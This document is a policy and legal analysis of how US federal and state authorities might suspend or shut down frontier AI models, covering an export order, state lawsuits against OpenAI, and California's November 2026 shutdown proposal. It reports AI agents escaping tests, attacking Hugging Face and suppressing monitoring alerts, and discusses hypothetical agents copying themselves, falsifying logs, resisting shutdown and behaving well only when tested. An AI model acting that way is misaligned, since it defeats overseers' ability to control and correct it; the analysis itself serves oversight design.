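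Contracts gave customers little help. Spencer Fane explained that 18 days was longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credit, but shorter than those that might let a customer end the contract. The firm advised companies to negotiate terms for government shutdowns and to require suppliers to show that they can substitute another model. These preparations would also make future shutdowns less harmful, and so easier for officials to justify.

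In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators argued that customers might choose a Chinese model if they could not predict when Washington would cut off an American one (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. That shows what investors expected, but a count of customers who switched would be stronger evidence, and the senators did not give one.

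### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit that ended early

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to Lutnick on 18 June, while both models were still off. Their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions. The representatives asked what the factual basis was for the claim about military intelligence, who had carried out the technical tests, and whether other models on the market had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

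The members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute on emerging technologies requires before the department identifies a technology for control. Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not follow the same process as export licences. That answer fits the regulation on military intelligence better than the statute on emerging technologies. The letter had cited both, but the members were asking about the statute.

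The senators asked nine questions in their August letter, several about fairness to the developer. They asked what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, and how it could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable vulnerability, and an ability too dangerous to release. The senators did not object to the government stopping models, but they wanted Congress to write public standards for doing so that still allowed quick action in an emergency.

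Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so the court challenge came from a customer, Legion. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcing it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Moloney (2025) likewise described judicial review of decisions on the department's blacklist of foreign companies as limited. A challenger can still argue that the department went beyond what Congress allowed, as Legion did.

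No judge ruled on that argument. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounted. It therefore remains unsettled whether using a model counts as exporting it, and the department could send another such letter. Review was available only after the shutdown, and only Lutnick, who had signed the order, reconsidered it in time to matter.

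### Bills for a dedicated power

Representative Ted Lieu of California, who signed the June letter to Lutnick, called the order "a blunt trade instrument" and argued that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown (Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*). He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (U.S. House of Representatives (2026), in *AI Kill Switch Act*). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model in proportion to the emergency (Lieu (2026), in *AI Kill Switch Act*). It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Companies would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider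 an order and 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The model would stay off for up to five days while the secretary reconsidered.

The secretary could act only after an incident outside structured testing. The incident would have to involve a loss of control, a model resisting shutdown or hiding what it was doing, or unintended conduct by a model that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because a person got past the safeguards and nobody alleged any resulting harm. The bill would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers untouched, so officials could use the same blunt powers in response to a similar jailbreak.

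In late June, Moran had also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report certain incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the Senate draft that would leave developers to challenge a blocked release in federal court had advanced by late October. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a federal law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

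## Florida and California take OpenAI to court under existing law

A state can ask a judge to restrain an AI company under existing law. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and judges have long had the power to stop a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. In autumn 2026 the attorneys general of Florida and California used such laws against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general asked for a halt to model development, while California's mainly asked for safer testing.

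### Florida's motion to halt development

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in Highlands County state court on 1 June 2026. Prosecutors had earlier read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. His main claim was under a consumer-protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* listed the other claims as negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

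OpenAI moved the case to federal court, and by mid-July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September, Cannon sent it back to state court because she had no jurisdiction over the state's claims, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported.

On 28 September Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction, which in Florida is an order restraining a defendant until trial. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from:

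- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without first giving written notice of what it collects and how it uses it;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about them;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT as having human attributes;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

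Only the first of these would stop a model, and it is broader and vaguer than anything in Anthropic's October letter. Read literally, it covers a small speech-transcription program as well as a frontier model. The press accounts do not specify who would count as an independent third party or what standard that party would apply. A judge would have to settle both points, because a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and so needs to know exactly what the injunction forbids. But the order would not necessarily stop all development, since OpenAI could continue with any model the third party had approved.

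Much of Uthmeier's evidence came from OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited the attack on Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal. Uthmeier wrote in the motion that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", and he quoted the company's leaders. Paul Christiano, a new board member, had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them.

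These statements are good evidence of danger, because companies seldom say such things about their own products. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke a consumer-protection law, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding the risk of losing control of its models when its leaders openly warn about it. A ban on developing new models would do little to protect a child in Florida who is using the current one.

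OpenAI responded by pointing to its September pause in training, which it had announced three days before the motion and would end only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said policy should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. The pause made the request less urgent, but OpenAI could end it whenever it chose, while the order Uthmeier requested would have required an outsider to agree first.

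Uthmeier argued that the trade practices act required him to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, which he could do by showing that he was likely to win at trial. But the provision he relied on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubted that the order would have any force outside Florida. An order limited to Florida could keep ChatGPT away from the state's children but probably could not halt a training run in another state.

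The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, so the court had gone more than six weeks without ruling on it. None of the press accounts mentions a request for a faster, shorter order, so the delay shows only how long a court can take to rule on an ordinary motion.

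On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). According to Hindustan Times, the attorneys general want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for that, so a judge who granted the order would either have to invent one or effectively ban OpenAI from developing such models.

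### California's suit over testing

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the agents that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. He named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and reserved the option to add up to 100 more. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

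Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a judge can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. An attorney general could therefore probably use the Unfair Competition Law to seek an injunction against a developer that broke SB 53, even though SB 53 itself provides only for fines in such a case.

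His second claim is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, he says that the danger unsafe testing poses to companies, government bodies and ordinary people online outweighs its benefits to society. This claim fits the facts better than Florida's case for halting development, because he wants to change the conduct that caused the harm.

Bonta asked for injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person reached by a misleading statement as a separate violation.

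The injunctions would affect testing most directly. They would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). None of the press accounts mentions a request to halt training, ban internal use or withdraw a released model. But an order to test only in a secure environment could still stop some work. If OpenAI could not build an environment that could contain its most capable model, it could not lawfully test that model, and it would be reckless to keep training it.

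The accounts do not mention a request for an interim order either. Without one, OpenAI does not have to change anything until it settles or loses at trial, which could be years away. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs' problems are no defence to a claim of deception, but they may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.

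Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, had asked for much more under the same two bodies of law. The nonprofits want a court in San Francisco to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Public Citizen announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice they are challenging has cost them money or property, which will be hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

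### How a Californian judge grants an injunction

Suppose the attorney general learns early on a Monday that a developer's internal agents are attacking hospital networks and the company refuses to stop them. Most of the procedure for what happens next is in section 527 of California's Code of Civil Procedure and the state's Rules of Court.

The attorney general files a complaint and applies for a temporary restraining order, supported by sworn statements from people who know the facts. He normally has to notify the developer by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, so if he gives notice by then on Monday, a judge can hear him on Tuesday. In exceptional circumstances he can give shorter notice, and occasionally none. To get an order without the usual weeks of notice, he must show that great or irreparable injury would occur before a full hearing. The judge can sign the order on the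 day of the hearing.

This restraining order is temporary. If a judge issues it without full notice, the court must hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason. The developer can postpone the hearing once to prepare its case, but the restraining order stays in force in the meantime. If the attorney general is not ready for the hearing, the judge must dissolve the order.

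In deciding on the preliminary injunction, the judge considers both how likely the attorney general is to win at trial and whether the public would suffer more without the order than the developer would with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Judges usually decide based on written statements, without hearing witnesses. The injunction lasts until the end of the trial unless the judge changes it. An attorney general who skips the restraining order and files an ordinary motion must give 16 court days' notice, or a little over three weeks.

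Either side can appeal the decision on a preliminary injunction, generally within 60 days of formal notice. The appeal court will usually overturn the decision only if the judge misunderstood the law or acted unreasonably. A restraining order would normally expire before the court could decide an ordinary appeal, so a developer would file an emergency petition with the court instead.

An order that forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal, but an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires the defendant to do something new. A ban on starting a training run would therefore remain in force, while an order to build a monitoring system, like the one Bonta reportedly wants, might not take effect until the appeal was over. The same problem would arise with an order enforcing OpenAI's proposed duty to build shutdown mechanisms. Bonta could avoid much of this problem by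 asking the judge to forbid certain tests until a secure environment exists. If a model is already in public use, the developer's lawyers might argue that withdrawing it counts as doing something new, and the courts would have to decide.

A case against Uber and Lyft shows how long it can take to enforce an injunction against a large technology company. In May 2020 Xavier Becerra, then attorney general and now governor-elect, and three city attorneys sued the two companies, partly under the Unfair Competition Law, for treating drivers as independent contractors. They asked for a preliminary injunction in late June, and a San Francisco judge granted it on 10 August. The appeal court put the order on hold ten days later and upheld it on 22 October. In November voters approved a measure that exempted the companies, so the order never took practical effect. A delay of several months was tolerable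 in a dispute about employment status, but would be too long if a model were about to help someone release a pathogen.

### When a public official sues

An attorney general has several advantages over a private plaintiff. One applies when a public body sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions. If the public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The California Supreme Court set out this rule in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous-waste site, reasoning that lawmakers had already decided that breaking such a law harms the public.

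The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harms on each side. A frontier developer could probably show such harm, since it might lose billions of dollars and its place in the market during a long suspension. The attorney general would then need real evidence of danger.

California also excuses public bodies from posting a bond. A private plaintiff must usually post one to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. For a frontier model, the bond could be so large that few nonprofits could raise the money.

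### What Anthropic's proposed statute would add

Anthropic's statute would not make the courts much faster. The attorney general can already ask for a restraining order on a day's notice, and he can already benefit from the presumption because the Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions.

Anthropic's proposal would mainly add a defined trigger for stopping a model. At present the attorney general has to show that a developer has broken the law or is likely to. But a company could take every precaution known to the industry, describe its risks honestly, and still end up with a model that can design a dangerous virus. That company may not have engaged in any unfair practice. A judge can sometimes stop a nuisance before it happens, but generally wants strong proof that the harm is coming. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophic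 harm. The developer would not have to be at fault.

A statute could also bring the evidence to court sooner. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in October, and he sued in mid-November, almost four months after the disclosure. An evaluator already inside the company could have given a sworn statement within days. Judges can already accept such statements, so a statute would help mainly by guaranteeing that a qualified outsider had seen the logs. The press accounts of Anthropic's letter do not suggest that an evaluator's findings would carry special weight in court. Legislators could give them that weight, for example by requiring a developer to rebut the findings of a highly rated evaluator.

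The third addition is an express power over internal use and development. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, which might already include suspending a model inside the company. The Associated Press reported that Bonta's complaint describes internally deployed agents that suppressed monitoring alerts, so he evidently thinks what happens inside a lab matters to the case. But a developer could argue that private research is not a business practice, or that suspending all internal use goes well beyond fixing the fault. If the statute named internal use and development, the first argument would fail and the second would be harder to make.

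California would also have an advantage over Florida because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. This gives California courts a power over the companies that Florida courts lack, and a court with that power can order a company to stop doing something elsewhere.

Judges would still have to choose between technical experts who disagree. A California judge can appoint an independent expert, but finding one with no ties to the developer, a rival or the evaluator would cause delay in an emergency. The state could prepare by keeping a list of experts already checked for conflicts of interest.

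### Free speech as a defence

A developer could argue that suspending a model violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent speech before it occurs, known as prior restraints. Suspending a chatbot would block millions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones, and users could argue that they had a right to receive the harmless ones.

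Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The issue has also come up in private suits over the Florida State University shooting. A widow told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accepted the second argument, Florida's claim of defective design would be at risk, but California's claims do not depend on ChatGPT being a product.

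The free-speech defence is weakest where Anthropic's proposal goes furthest beyond an ordinary product recall, because a training run publishes nothing and an agent that breaks into a server is not expressing an opinion. A state that suspends such activity because of what the model can do, regardless of the views in its answers, is regulating conduct. Courts give states more room to do that, even when it incidentally restricts some speech. A short suspension based on specific evidence would also be easier for the state to justify than an open-ended ban like the one the nonprofits want.

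Publishing a model's weights is a harder case. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence before its author published it. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Weights are less like speech than source code is, because people cannot read them. But an open-weight developer would certainly raise the comparison if a judge blocked a release. Once the weights were public, winning that argument would no longer help the state.

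### Federal law as a defence

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. In the Florida case, Cannon rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law governs a subject so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one and belongs in federal court. Her ruling did not settle whether any federal law overrides Florida's claims, and OpenAI can still argue in state court that one does.

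A developer would need a conflicting federal law to defeat a Californian suspension. The voluntary testing system that the White House set up in June 2026 is unlikely to qualify, because Congress did not enact it and developers have no legal duty to take part. Congress could pass a law that expressly blocked state action, but it rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in July 2025. That autumn, Bonta and 35 other attorneys general opposed another attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. A future ban might override statutes aimed at AI, including a suspension power written for frontier models, but spare general consumer-protection and nuisance law, so that suits like Bonta's could continue.

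A developer might also argue that California was regulating the whole country, since suspending a model's development or worldwide service would affect people in every state. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a Californian law on how farmers treat pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. California's case would be weaker if a federal agency relied on the suspended model, for example to defend against cyberattacks. The federal government could then argue that the state was obstructing its work, and a judge might exempt that agency's use from the order.

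## California's November 2026 proposal for shutdown by state order

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report that Newsom had ordered in September from California's Government Operations Agency, recommended letting state officials order a shutdown at once. The developer could then challenge the order in court. This would be faster than Bonta's suit against OpenAI, in which he must persuade a judge before the company has to change anything. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and the four outside advisers. It dated the report 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. This account of the proposal relies on his announcement and on press and expert accounts, which differ on some important details.

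The recommendations overlap with both October letters, as far as press accounts describe them:

| | OpenAI's letter | Anthropic's letter | November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut models down | Developers must build mechanisms and use them | Every frontier developer should have it | Developers must plan for it, and independent evaluators check the plan |
| Cloud companies | Responsible for the operations they control | No role reported | Developers prepare their plans with them |
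| Who can force a stop | Nobody named | A judge, at the attorney general's request | State officials |
| Danger required | A threat, which triggers the developer's own duty | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control, that the developer has not dealt with |
| The court's part | None reported | Decides before the stop | Reviews the stop afterwards |
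| Outside checks | Yearly audits, plus technical assessments when serious risks arise | Evaluators with access like that of a company's risk staff | Continuing assessment by state-licensed evaluators |
| Choosing and paying evaluators | No reform reported | State-run fund, state ratings, possible assignment by lot or rotation | Possible assignment by the state; payment left to legislators |

Two years earlier, SB 1047 had combined a shutdown duty with a right for the attorney general to sue, and Newsom had asked about kill switches and on-site evaluators before either company wrote to him. The overlap therefore does not show that the agency borrowed from the companies, and no account reports that it did.

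### The developer's shutdown plan

Each large developer would have to prepare a plan for containing and shutting down its models. Al Bayan reported that the plan would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, and that developers would coordinate it with their cloud providers. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) described a system with several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch. OpenAI had asked for much the same range of mechanisms in its letter.

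The two proposals may differ on cloud companies. OpenAI would give these companies duties, whereas accounts of the report mention only the developer's duty to coordinate with them. If an agent changed the passwords on its developer's rented servers and locked out the developer's engineers, the cloud company could still disconnect the machines. If the law didn't require the cloud company to do this, the developer would need a contract requiring it to act at any hour, after only a phone call.

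Independent evaluators would check the plan. According to Wiblin, developers would also have to "red-team" it, or have people deliberately try to make the shutdown fail. These people would look at whether the model could resist or copy its weights elsewhere, and whether outsiders could get into the shutdown controls.

A tester could check whether an agent resists shutdown by giving it a long task in a sealed environment, starting the shutdown halfway through, and seeing whether anything was still running an hour later. Copying is easier to guard against because a frontier model's weights fill a very large file. The developer can limit how much data leaves its servers, and the tester can see whether an agent finds a way around the limit. The shutdown controls need protection because anyone who took them over could cut off a service that banks and hospitals rely on. Requiring two employees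 to approve a full shutdown would make a takeover harder but would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

A model that recognises a test might cooperate during it and then resist shutdown in a real emergency, so a passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. The tests would still reveal ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten copy of the model on a research server. They would also partly address Anthropic's warning about false reassurance.

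Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compared a mandatory kill switch to a rule that businesses must have fire extinguishers. The comparison fits the developer's duty well, but the state's power to order a shutdown is more like a fire marshal's authority to evacuate a building.

### When officials could step in

The developer would have to act first. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency) reported that, to order a shutdown, officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.

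The first of these grounds is almost the same as Anthropic's, but the second is broader. Suppose an agent inside a company has copied itself to a server its developer doesn't know about and is falsifying its activity logs. It has hurt nobody, and no one can say what it will do next. Anthropic's letter would require the attorney general to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas under the November report the loss of control might be enough, depending on how legislators defined "serious".

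The accounts differ on how the developer must have failed before the state could step in. CalMatters wrote that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system, while Wiblin wrote that it would apply when a company isn't already acting. According to Al Bayan, the state could also step in when a company is unable to act. The difference would matter if a developer had spent two days cutting off agents one by one while others carried on attacking. The developer would be neither refusing nor idle, so the state could clearly intervene only under Al Bayan's version. Legislators should adopt that version, because victims are no better off when a developer tries and fails than when it doesn't try.

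None of the accounts identifies the official who would issue the order; they refer only to "state officials" or the state. The attorney general would have to defend the order in court, so he might be careful about the evidence, but his office has little engineering expertise. The Government Operations Agency will run the scheme for certifying evaluators, so it should come to know more about the models. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is used to making quick decisions at night, and it already receives developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, under a duty set out in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

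UA.News reported that Cal OES would have to investigate after every shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. If it also issued the orders, it would be investigating its own decisions. This is a good reason to have someone else issue the orders, or to have a body that had no part in them investigate.

### Limits on the order

Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. A full shutdown would be the last resort, Al Bayan reported. For instance, if one coding product gave its agents too much network access, officials could order the developer to suspend that product and leave the model running elsewhere. Anthropic's circuit breaker follows the same principle, but the developer chooses the level at which to stop.

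Officials can choose a smaller measure only if they know which ones the developer can carry out, which they could learn from the tested shutdown plan. The Commerce Department had no such plan to consult in June, when its order aimed at foreign users cut off everyone's access to two Anthropic models.

The rule also creates a risk that officials will do too little. In the first hours of an emergency, nobody may know whether the fault lies in one product or in the model's weights. An official who suspends the whole model may later have to explain to a judge why a smaller step would not have worked. To avoid that, officials may try the smaller step first and lose a day. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring courts to judge the order on what the official knew at the time.

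The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, which would make it harder for officials to keep a model offline while they bargained over other matters. In June, by contrast, Lutnick obtained promises from Anthropic about its future models as well as about the jailbreak.

But a danger can pass before anyone has fixed its cause. Once a developer has stopped every agent involved in an attack, the attack is over, even if the next copy of the model would behave the same way. The state would therefore need a way to require repairs after the model came back into use. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supporters' comments, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project listed a power to require "corrective action" among the recommendations. With that power, the state could keep a faulty model under restrictions without stretching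 the meaning of an emergency.

### Court review after the shutdown

Under California's November proposal, a shutdown order would take effect immediately and remain in force during a legal challenge, according to Al Bayan. UA.News reported that the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction against the order, so the model would stay off unless a judge suspended it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's letter, as reported, would let an official stop a model before a judge had ruled, and Anthropic's would require the state to persuade the judge.

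The recommendation is closer to the provisional remedy in Anthropic's June framework, though Anthropic's remedy would lapse unless a court upheld it. The accounts of the November report mention no expiry date for an order, so a small developer that could not afford a lawsuit might have to wait for the state to decide that the danger was over.

A California judge can already hear a request for a restraining order the day after it is filed, and sometimes sooner, so a state order would save about a day, plus the hours that lawyers spend preparing sworn statements. A day is a long time if agents are spreading through hospital networks, but if a developer is planning to release a dangerous model next month, the state loses little by going to a judge first.

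Wiblin expects developers to challenge the shutdown power as a violation of due process, the constitutional rule that a government must normally hold a fair hearing before it takes someone's property. The US Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld a federal law under which inspectors could immediately halt mining that put the public in imminent danger. A mine's operator could request temporary relief, which officials had to answer within five days, and could then go to court. The justices held that prompt review after the order was enough, and noted that the law gave inspectors fairly specific criteria.

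California's shutdown power would probably be upheld on the same reasoning if legislators wrote it carefully. The hardest ground to defend would be a serious risk of losing control, because engineers disagree about what counts as losing control of a model, whereas a dam inspector can point to cracks. The statute would be easier to defend if it listed observable signs, such as an agent running on servers its developer did not authorise or disabling its own monitoring. It would also be easier to defend if it set a deadline for the first hearing, which none of the accounts mentions.

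### The evaluators behind the order

Officials would need someone to tell them what was happening inside a developer's systems. SB 813 had already provided for the state to certify independent evaluators but left developers free to ignore them. The agency recommended requiring large developers to undergo these evaluations.

According to UA.News, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed evaluators would turn them into tests. The evaluators would have enough access to assess models continuously and would give the state their unredacted findings. Testing would run through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's announcement. Unlike OpenAI's technical assessors, these evaluators would not have to wait until someone decided that a serious risk had arisen.

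Unredacted findings would also let officials read the most important paragraphs, which would otherwise be blacked out, before deciding on a shutdown. But the state would then hold a detailed account of the weaknesses in several rival companies' models, and foreign intelligence services and criminals would be eager to read it. The state would have to protect those files about as well as the developers protect theirs.

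According to Wiblin, the developer would bear the burden of proving that it met the standards, so the evaluator would not have to prove a violation. If the developer could not prove this, a court could bar it from developing models further until it did. This second way of stopping a model is slower than the emergency order and involves a judge from the start. It is closer to Anthropic's proposal than the emergency order is, but it does not require an imminent catastrophe. It would work well against a developer that hid its logs, because missing evidence would count against the developer.

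The proposal depends on evaluators being willing to report bad news despite the "soft pressure" from labs that Saurous of METR had described to state senators. The agency recommended that California license evaluators and revoke the licenses of those that were not independent or expert enough, CalMatters reported. It also recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies choose their own evaluators.

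A licence gives an evaluator a reason to be strict only if the state can tell when the evaluator has been lenient. The state could check by having a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests. If the state assigned evaluators to developers, it would deal with the pressure to be lenient more directly, because a developer could not switch evaluators after a harsh report.

The agency was less definite about payment than Anthropic, which had proposed a state-run fund. In a comment the governor published, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, noted that the report left the questions of "who pays and selects" to the Legislature. A separate recommendation seems to assume that developers will keep paying auditors directly, since it suggests a surcharge on those fees to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. Developers could pay an evaluator directly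 without much harm to its independence if the state chose the evaluator and set the fee.

The agency also recommended that developers report most serious incidents within 48 hours, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and an imminent catastrophic risk within 24 hours. Wiblin wrote that they would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. This would close the gap in SB 53 that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. The reports would not help officials much in the first hours of an attack, when a warning from an on-site evaluator would reach them sooner.

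AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed a change that would classify companies as large frontier developers if they spend heavily on AI research and development, whatever their revenue. Anthropic's June framework took a similar approach.

### Copies on outside servers

The agency acknowledged that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent outside servers. A state order would bind only the developer, so it would not make downloaded open-weight models or stolen weights any easier to disable.

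If an agent has copied itself, the copy may have no owner to receive an order. If the copy is on a rented server, the cloud company may be in another state or country, where a Californian official has no authority and would have to ask for help. If the copy has moved to a hacked office computer, investigators must first find the machine, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong.

The recommendations do more to prevent these cases than to deal with them afterward. Tests of whether a model can copy itself take place before it escapes, and the baseline standards could require strong security for unreleased weights. The standards would also apply to an open-weight model before its release, but it is less clear whether they would let the state forbid publication. A planned release is not usually an emergency, so officials would probably have to go through a court, which is slower, and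 the developer could raise the free-speech objections that apply to any limit on publishing weights.

### Reactions

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion on issues like independent evaluation, CalMatters reported. The remarks CalMatters quoted did not mention the shutdown power. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called for regulators to be able to block training and deployment, which suggests that Anthropic might accept a stronger state role than it proposed in its October letter. thezvi noted that Amodei presented his five principles as a minimum and opposed broad federal preemption of state laws.

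CalMatters did not quote a response from OpenAI. Wiblin pointed out that the chief executives of both companies had called for outside evaluators with very broad access inside every frontier developer, so the companies are unlikely to oppose that recommendation in principle. They have more reason to resist an emergency order that takes effect before a hearing.

The comments collected by the governor's office were all favourable. The most informative came from Bullock, who had expected the kill switch to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by what the agency wrote about emergency shutdown. He warned that much of the value of the incident-reporting rules would depend on details that only a bill could settle. Andrew Freedman praised the report as a detailed roadmap but expected disputes over logistics, timing, costs, and state and federal powers.

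Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, called the report "excellent" in *AI #197*. He had found Amodei's plan inadequate, so his approval carries more weight than that of the governor's allies. Wiblin also admired California's plan but wanted it to go further in places, and worried that there were too few qualified evaluators to examine every lab in depth.

CalMatters also noted that the agency considered only catastrophic risk and left out discrimination by automated systems, job losses and harm to children's mental health. People who helped write the recommendations replied that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible for discrimination, which an auditor can measure, but less so for job losses, which depend on what employers do with a model that works as intended.

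### The Legislature's choices from 7 December

Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. They seem to favor outside checks on AI companies, having passed SB 813 and AB 1405 earlier in the year. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". According to Wiblin, the speaker of the Assembly has said that AI safety will be a top priority.

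Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. He also mentioned safety standards, independent verification and incident reporting. Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention another of the agency's recommendations, the authority to cap the share of a company's computing power used by AI systems doing AI research. The cap is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Unlike a shutdown order, it would restrict development before a model had caused an emergency.

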